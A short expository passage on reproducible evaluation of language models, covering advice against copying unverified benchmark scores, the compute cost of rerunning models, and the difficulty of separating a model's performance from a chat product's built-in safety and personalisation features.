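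"Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models" advises researchers not to copy other people's scores unless they can verify that the same code produced both sets. If copying is unavoidable, they should mark the copied scores clearly. Following this advice means rerunning every model in the comparison, which takes a lot of computation for models that write long answers and is impossible for models that their developers never released.

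Some companies offer a model only as part of a chat product with built-in safety controls or personalisation. An evaluator can measure the product but can't separate the model's performance from the effect of those features.
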